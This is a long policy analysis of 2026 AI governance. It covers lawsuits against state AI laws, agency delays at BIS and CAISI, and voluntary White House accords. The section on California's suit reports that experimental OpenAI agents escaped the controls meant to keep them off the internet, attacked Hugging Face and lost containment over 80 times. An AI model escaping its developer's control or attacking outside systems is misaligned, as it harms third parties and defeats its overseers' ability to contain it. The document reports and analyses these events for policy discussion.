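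The Justice Department moved on April 24 to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. Executive Order 14365 had created a task force in the department for such cases. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The frontier safety laws contain no comparable duty, so the department would need a different argument to challenge them.

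No judge ruled on any of these claims before the law changed. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed and barred penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after a future ruling on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The local news site Rocky Mountain Voice reports that xAI's 28-day period for requesting the injunction would begin only after Weiser finished writing detailed rules.

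Colorado repealed the Act on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement dropped mandatory bias audits and some disclosure duties. In early October, enforcement was still suspended and Weiser's office was preparing a hearing on the new rules, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

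Colorado legislators would probably have weakened the original Act even if xAI had not sued, though the suit may have made them act sooner. The governor had wanted changes since he signed the Act, and its sponsor was already discussing a replacement in March, before the suit. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), by contrast, presents the new bill as a response to the litigation.

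The suit had a clearer effect on enforcement. A state attorney general usually enforces a law and defends it in court, and Weiser was "already skeptical of the Act", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. He and the company suing him agreed to pause enforcement. When the official who defends a law has doubts about it, a challenger can get enforcement suspended for a long time without winning a legal argument.

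### How the threat of a suit changes a bill

Legislators who expect a lawsuit draft bills differently, and some of the changes are improvements. Bernal's ruling gives them a reason to list precisely what companies must disclose, and the trade-secret claim a reason to allow redactions, as SB 53 does.

The severability clauses in the California and New York laws look more valuable after the climate ruling. The lower court must now decide whether California's emissions law can stand without the blocked requirement to report on suppliers and customers. If it cannot, Morrison Foerster expects the state to lose the whole law for the time being.

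Evidence gathered before legislators vote on a law also matters in court. The Ninth Circuit found that California had submitted no evidence linking reports on suppliers' emissions with lower emissions. It also rejected the state's claim to be preventing misleading speech, because the record did not support that claim. Newsom's expert report on frontier AI could help California avoid the same problem with SB 53, because it explains why disclosure would be useful.

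Other changes make a law safer in court but less useful. For example, a sponsor could drop the requirement that companies say which risks they consider unacceptable but still require them to publish their test results. The remaining duties would be more factual, but companies would not have made a promise about risk that they could be held to. If a legislator removes a clause for fear of a lawsuit, no court decides whether the clause would have survived one.

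### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Litigation can also put pressure on groups that campaign for oversight. Musk had sued OpenAI over its plans to restructure, and in 2025 OpenAI used that case to send subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. They included The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and Encode, a sponsor of SB 53.

That October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, including any with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

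Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, which raised fair questions about who funded the group and whether it was coordinating with him. This is a reasonable explanation for asking about money, but a poor one for asking about messages on a state bill that had nothing to do with OpenAI's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

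The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom had signed before Calvin publicly described them, but they may discourage other groups. A nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and set aside other work to handle a dispute over documents that a large company can treat as a routine expense.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Officials have also started to use the courts. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over a cyberattack that the company's experimental models carried out in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 AI agents (models that act with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

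California is suing OpenAI on two legal theories. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it tested its models in secure and closely monitored conditions. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and missed signs that they had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

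OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely, and that the incident had not affected customer data or its services.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, the penalty would be about

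80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But courts can also count a misleading statement once for each person it misled. If a million Californians had relied on OpenAI's assurances, the penalty could reach

1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

These figures show how much power a judge would have over the outcome, though neither is a forecast. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which leaves less room for such extremes, and its narrow definition of an incident may not cover an attack that physically hurt nobody. The older consumer law could therefore be much stronger than SB 53.

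The investigation has already produced information the public did not have. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta's office accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but the lawsuit lets the state test them by asking a judge to order OpenAI to hand over records.

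### Other states and the nonprofits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and has asked for a halt to new model development. Eight more attorneys general sued the company on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported. They accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases helped users harm themselves or others. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

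These claims about ChatGPT fit consumer law better than Bonta's do, because they concern a product on the market and people who used it. But they do less for frontier oversight, since a court could make OpenAI protect teenagers from its chatbot without examining how the company contains a more capable, unreleased model.

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits made a broader request to the same San Francisco court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked it to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of violating the Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

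An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. Winning the remedy will be much harder, because a judge would have to find that the danger justifies stopping the work of five companies, including work on models that nobody has yet built.

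### The limits of old laws and slow courts

The first difficulty for most of these plaintiffs is proving harm. Hugging Face said that the attackers accessed five customer datasets, a real injury but far from a catastrophe. The nonprofits rely partly on the companies' own warnings, such as the statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI's future has a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". Such a warning is embarrassing in court, but it does not prove that a particular model will hurt anyone.

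Consumer law punishes false statements more readily than dangerous conduct. California Attorney General Rob Bonta can accuse OpenAI of deception because the company promised careful monitoring. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception, so lawsuits alone give companies a reason to say less. Statutes such as SB 53 help to correct this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that officials can hold them to.

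Courts are also slow. Local governments in California began suing lead paint manufacturers for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A preliminary injunction would be faster, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge before the parties had exchanged most of the evidence.

If Bonta wins, the judge will have to decide what OpenAI must do to end the nuisance. That could mean specifying how isolated a test environment must be, or when it has to stop an experiment. Judges can appoint experts to help, and they often approve a settlement that the parties have written. A settlement could work like a detailed safety law. This would still be a form of democratic oversight because Bonta is an elected official, but legislators would not debate the terms and OpenAI's competitors would not have to follow them.

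### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

A September 2026 lawsuit makes it harder for AI companies to achieve safety by private agreement. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

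The plaintiffs argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to compete less, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs will first have to prove that an agreement exists. Four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and Altman's reply was partly about wanting a federal framework. They would also need to show what subscribers lost, which means estimating how good the models would have been without a slowdown.

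An agreement between AI companies to delay their models may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that question to Congress. AI companies defending an agreement to delay their models would be making much the same argument. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that they had agreed only on common safety tests, since courts are more tolerant of technical standards than of limits on output.

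The legal risk can therefore discourage cooperation even if this suit fails. A company's lawyers may tell it not to discuss the timing of its models with rivals, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

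Companies can lawfully ask the government to impose the same limits on all of them, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. A statute such as the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, would replace a private agreement with a public rule. Congress could also grant an exemption for safety talks, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. He argued that it would let the most powerful companies in history collude.

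## Delay and weak capacity in government agencies

A law that survives the courts can still have little effect if the agency that carries it out is delayed. After a president or governor signs a measure, officials may have to find money, hire staff, write detailed rules and consult the public before any company has to change what it does. If they never finish, companies are affected much as they would be by a veto, though nobody has to vote or give reasons.

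### From a signature to a binding duty

A federal agency usually begins by drafting a proposed rule. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the draft with other departments. The agency then publishes it and invites comments, often for 30 to 60 days. After considering them, the agency writes a final rule, which OMB usually reviews as well. Companies normally get at least 30 more days before the rule takes effect.

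Unless Congress sets a deadline, an agency can spend as long as it likes on most of these steps. The government regularly publishes a list of the rules agencies are working on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*, the list includes a category for "long-term" actions, on which agencies expect to do nothing in the next 12 months. A rule can stay in that category without anyone having rejected it.

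White House review can end a draft rule before the public sees it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. OMB's website recorded the withdrawal without an explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

President Trump made new rules harder to issue in early 2025, when he ordered agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Federal agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory actions in the 2025 fiscal year, the government's *Regulatory Reform Report* shows. The order exempts rules on national security, so it might not apply to a rule on dangerous AI models. But the totals suggest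 that the administration had little interest in new rules of any kind.

### The reporting rule for large training runs

The Commerce Department proposed a binding rule for frontier developers but failed to finish it. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the department to make developers of powerful models report on their work. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published a proposed rule on September 11, 2024.

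The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), covered any company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next six months. California later adopted the same threshold. The proposal also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the training threshold in

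10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training is slower than the theoretical maximum, but officials would still have learned from the cluster reports who could train a frontier model and who planned to.

Under the rule, companies would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of their plans every three months and had 30 days to answer its questions. BIS would have asked how they secured their training runs, who held the model weights, and what adversarial testing had found, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. The answers would have stayed confidential, and the rule would not have limited what companies could train.

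BIS expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. LawAI, a legal research group, noted that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rule, but not for breaking a voluntary commitment. It thought a court challenge was unlikely and expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

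BIS relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. The act lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence, so BIS had to explain why the military needed to know about safety tests. It argued that both the armed forces and their enemies might use these models.

Biden's order and Trump's inauguration were 448 days apart. BIS and the public used the time as follows:

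317 days to publish a proposal + 30 days for comments + 101 days without a final rule = 448 days.

Public comment therefore accounted for less than 7% of the time.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Commerce never finalized the reporting rule and seems not to have formally withdrawn the proposal either. The *Regulatory Reform Report* does not list the proposal among the actions the department completed in fiscal 2025.

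Finishing the rule in the last 101 days might not have saved it. Congress can overturn a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber if the president agrees, and Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025. But opponents would have had to hold a vote or justify the repeal in a new rulemaking, whereas they could abandon an unfinished proposal without doing either.

The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left the underlying statute in place. A later president could order a similar rule as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act's powers in force.

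### CAISI's history and legal powers

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the abbreviation CAISI is still common.

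Congress did not have to approve either change, because no statute establishes the centre. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can redirect or close the centre.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In early November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

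CAISI has also told the public less about its test results. On June 26 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in mid-June, so the halt either began after that assessment or did not cover every model.

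Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The move is not undemocratic in itself, since the president is elected and a commerce secretary is not. The risk to oversight is greater if the centre also stays silent, because voters and Congress then cannot check whether politics has changed a finding.

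The centre cannot compel a company to do anything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing, and assigns it to make voluntary agreements with developers and help industry write voluntary standards. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the same small staff tests American companies' models and defends those companies abroad.

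A developer can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one and later withdraw. CSIS lists agreements with five developers, not including Meta. Because the government centre that makes these agreements needs the companies' goodwill to get access, its staff have a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even without instructions to keep quiet.

The centre also relies on private companies for some of its tools. In October 2026 Scale, an AI data company, published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Partnerships like this give the government expertise it could not easily afford. However, Meta bought almost half of Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by one developer is helping to write the tests for all of them. This conflict of interest matters less if outside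 scientists can examine the test and the government runs it.

### CAISI's budget

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives a figure of $15 million, possibly because it counts different costs, and says even this is too little for the centre's tasks.

Republicans have said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs more resources. According to FedScoop (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding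 its expertise now.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. That comes to

$5 billion ÷ 366 days ≈ $13.7 million a day.

In 2024, then, OpenAI spent more on research computing every day than CAISI now receives in a year.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs far less than developing one. The number of people the budget can pay for is a more useful measure. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Those people would have to test models from at least five American developers and several Chinese ones for risks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most federal salaries are also capped at a little under $200,000, well below what frontier developers offer experienced researchers.

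Money alone would not give the centre the power to demand access. But that power would achieve little without enough staff to use it.

New York will soon have to staff the office that will administer its RAISE Act. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which knows how to supervise large companies such as banks and insurers. When Governor Hochul signed the law, she said the office would assess large developers and publish a yearly report. It will also receive incident reports and companies' disclosure statements. The office will need people who understand frontier models, and it will compete for them with the developers, CAISI and other states. If it cannot hire them, it may do little more than collect what companies submit.

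### Start dates and the pace of AI

Even a well-staffed agency cannot enforce a duty before the duty takes effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table shows how much time horizons would grow during each delay at that rate.

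| Measure | Signed | Duties begin | Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 12 months | About 11 times |
| Illinois SB 315, first duties | July 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 5 to 6 months | About 3 times |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | July 2026 | January 1, 2028 | 17 to 18 months | About 30 times |
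| SAFE AI Act, most provisions | Not enacted | 18 months after enactment | 18 months | 32 times |

For the SAFE AI Act, the calculation is

18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2^5 = 32.

In November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

This does not mean models would become 32 times as dangerous, or even 32 times as useful. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that fails half the time may be unsuitable for work where mistakes have serious consequences. The figure doesn't measure whether a model could help make a pathogen or would try to escape its developer's control. Safeguards could also improve during those 18 months. The trend may slow too, and if doubling took six months, the growth would be eightfold.

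The calculation suggests how outdated a law could be by the time it takes effect. Legislators might write testing requirements for models that can do a day's work, but models might be able to do months of work by the time the requirements apply. A requirement to keep a safety framework up to date can adapt to new models, while a list of specific tests may need replacing before anyone has used it.

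The table overstates the effect of New York's delay, because California's similar law covered the same large developers for almost all of that time. No state law requires outside audits before Illinois's begin. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary White House accord. That is a year before the Illinois audits begin, but a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

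### What officials do not know

Officials learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that make them. They know least about models that a company uses internally but has not released, because customers and independent researchers cannot test these models and report what they find, as they can with released ones. California requires companies to submit summaries of risk from internal use, but these help only partly because each company decides how to assess that risk.

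Incident reports depend on the developer as well. A state's reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly does not have to report the incidents it misses. In the Hugging Face attack, even a 72-hour deadline would not have started until the victim alerted OpenAI.

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, since a detailed account of how they protect their model weights could help someone steal them. But the same secrecy can also hide an embarrassing test result. The training-run rule would have given officials this information in confidence. Voters would still have learned little, but officials would have known which questions to ask the company.

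Many people with the relevant expertise move between government and the companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. The government needs people who have worked at developers, because outsiders may not know where to look for problems. However, an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to antagonise it. Barring officials from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave government would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would make government jobs less attractive to the people the government most needs.

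Federal law contains stronger powers than CAISI's. According to the Federal Register notice, the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These powers are for purposes connected with national defence, so they could not support every kind of AI oversight, but they could give officials information about unreleased models without a company's consent.

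### The case for slow procedure

A slower process can produce a better rule. BIS asked the public how it should collect and store the information from developers. A single government file describing every frontier developer's training plans and security measures would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a rushed reporting system could have made its theft more likely.

Public comment is also fairer than private consultation, because small companies and critics can see the proposal and respond to it. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

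A careful record also helps a rule survive in court, because judges can strike it down if the agency ignored a serious objection. Tran and colleagues describe researchers' argument that agencies respond to comments partly to build records they can defend. California lacked such a record for part of its climate disclosure case.

Slow procedure can also make a rule more durable, because an agency that wants to repeal a final rule usually has to go through the same steps. Rules made quickly can be short-lived, as with the AI chip export rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It took effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply with its licensing requirements until May 15, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, and a senior official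 called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

These arguments justify taking time to gather evidence and answer objections, but not leaving a proposal untouched or the testing centre without a permanent director.

### Faster designs

An agency can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The Commerce Department used one in November 2026 to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). The rule was the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The department can evidently act quickly when its leaders want it to, so weak capacity does not explain every delay. But export controls are exempt from many of the usual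 rulemaking requirements. An agency issuing a safety rule under another statute would need a good legal reason, or permission from Congress, to skip prior comment.

Emergency powers are faster still. The June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's models required no new rule. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, according to Hashim and colleagues. Until the rest of the Act took effect, the secretary could stop a dangerous model but might lack the evaluators needed to identify one. Congress could reduce this problem by giving evaluators access from the first day, even if the safety standards took longer to write.

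Other simple duties could take effect as soon as a law is signed. In January 2024, only 88 days after Biden's order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. The survey asked for much of the information that the later rule would have collected every quarter. Congress could similarly require developers to start reporting training runs, disclosing incidents and preserving test records immediately, and give them longer to arrange audits.

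Congress can also write a default rule that applies if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned companies from disposing of untreated waste on land if the standards were late. This gave industry a reason to want the agency to finish. A frontier AI law could require developers to give government evaluators full access until the agency issued its testing rules. Companies would have to be able to comply with the default, since otherwise they would be penalized for the agency's delay.

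## Voluntary accords and informal review in place of law

Officials who do not want to wait for a statute or a rule can ask companies for voluntary commitments, which need no vote or public comment and can start the day the companies sign them. The federal government has relied on such commitments since 2023. In 2026 it also began to influence which customers could use new models, under a framework it has not published.

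### How a pledge can displace a statute

A pledge competes with a bill because either can satisfy voters who want somebody to act after an alarming incident. Voters see the signing ceremony, but few will check whether the pledge contains a penalty. Legislators who would rather not choose between voters and companies can then justify waiting to see whether the companies keep their word. The companies can later reinterpret, weaken or drop the pledge without a legislative vote.

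The pledge does not have to change many minds. Suppose 62 senators would vote to end debate on a frontier AI bill, and a new pledge persuades three of them to give it a year. The bill then has

62 − 3 = 59 votes,

one too few, even if all three still want a law eventually.

Delaying legislation can be sensible if companies keep their promises and outsiders can check that they do. A statute adds little except paperwork when companies would do what it requires anyway, and a trial period may show which safeguards work.

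### The 2023 commitments and how well companies kept them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models with outside help before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The first seven companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but no such federal regulations followed.

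Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53%. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about

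(16 × 17%) ÷ 5 ≈ 54%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero because it disclosed nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The 17% is therefore good evidence that the public could not check whether companies protected their weights, but weak evidence that they failed to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments. A statute can also let officials inspect sensitive records in confidence.

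### The June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 asked developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. It also asked them to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access, and told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls the order a major change from a more laissez-faire approach and notes that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft.

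Trump's order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A president can instruct federal employees by executive order, but needs a power from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on a company. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers. Trump's review programme was voluntary, and even a company that took part could give the government very little time, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum.

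### How far the White House approves releases in practice

Within weeks, officials went beyond what the order described. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

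Both accounts could be literally true, since officials might decide who gets the model first without ever approving its launch. If a company sells mainly to other businesses, choosing its early customers would give the government much of the power that licensing would.

The White House says it finished its review framework on August 1. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the White House described the framework only in general terms and that many details stayed confidential. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

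A company has a reason to agree to a voluntary request if it cannot tell how the government would respond to a refusal. The government has other ways to hurt a company. In June officials used export controls to cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models, and they also award large contracts. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says that the administration has also retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how others could use their technology. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that is suing for the framework's release, but a cautious company might reach the same conclusion.

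There is fairly strong evidence that officials control early access to some models, but much weaker evidence that they decide whether a model is released at all. Nobody can settle that second question without seeing the framework.

Early access is also valuable to customers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank or software company that gets a model before its rivals can find its own security flaws sooner, and perhaps build products sooner. Officials who choose members without published criteria could reward political friends, and an excluded company would struggle to prove favouritism.

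Secrecy may also favour some developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the framework are large, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. George Stigler's theory that established firms benefit from regulation fits this case well, although no legislature wrote the rules.

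### The text of the September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord's name comes from Trump, who ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The accord has one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

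- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

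This structure is sensible because the internal team can catch routine failures, the auditor can catch failures that the team misses or hides, and directors can overrule managers who ignore both. It also covers training, when a model can already cause harm, and companies that may fall below the state laws' computing threshold, such as Meta and Nvidia.

However, the main verb is "should", which usually expresses advice. Statutes and contracts normally use "must" or "shall" to create a duty. Another line in the accord partly offsets this by committing the signatories to the measures whether or not they become laws or regulations, a step it says may eventually make sense. That line sets no date or triggering event for codification.

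Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Unlike the Illinois audit law, the accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it, no official to enforce it and no requirement to publish what an auditor finds.

Companies may still face some legal risk if they break the pledge. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue over deceptive statements, and California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company said about its testing. But a vague promise is harder to prove false than a specific one, and a company that says it "should" have an auditor has not claimed to have one.

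### The administration's reasons and its critics' replies

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

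The best argument for the accord is speed. Six rivals agreed to outside audits within weeks of the warnings from AI company employees, while Congress had spent years without passing a law. Companies can also revise their own controls more easily than statutory ones as models change.

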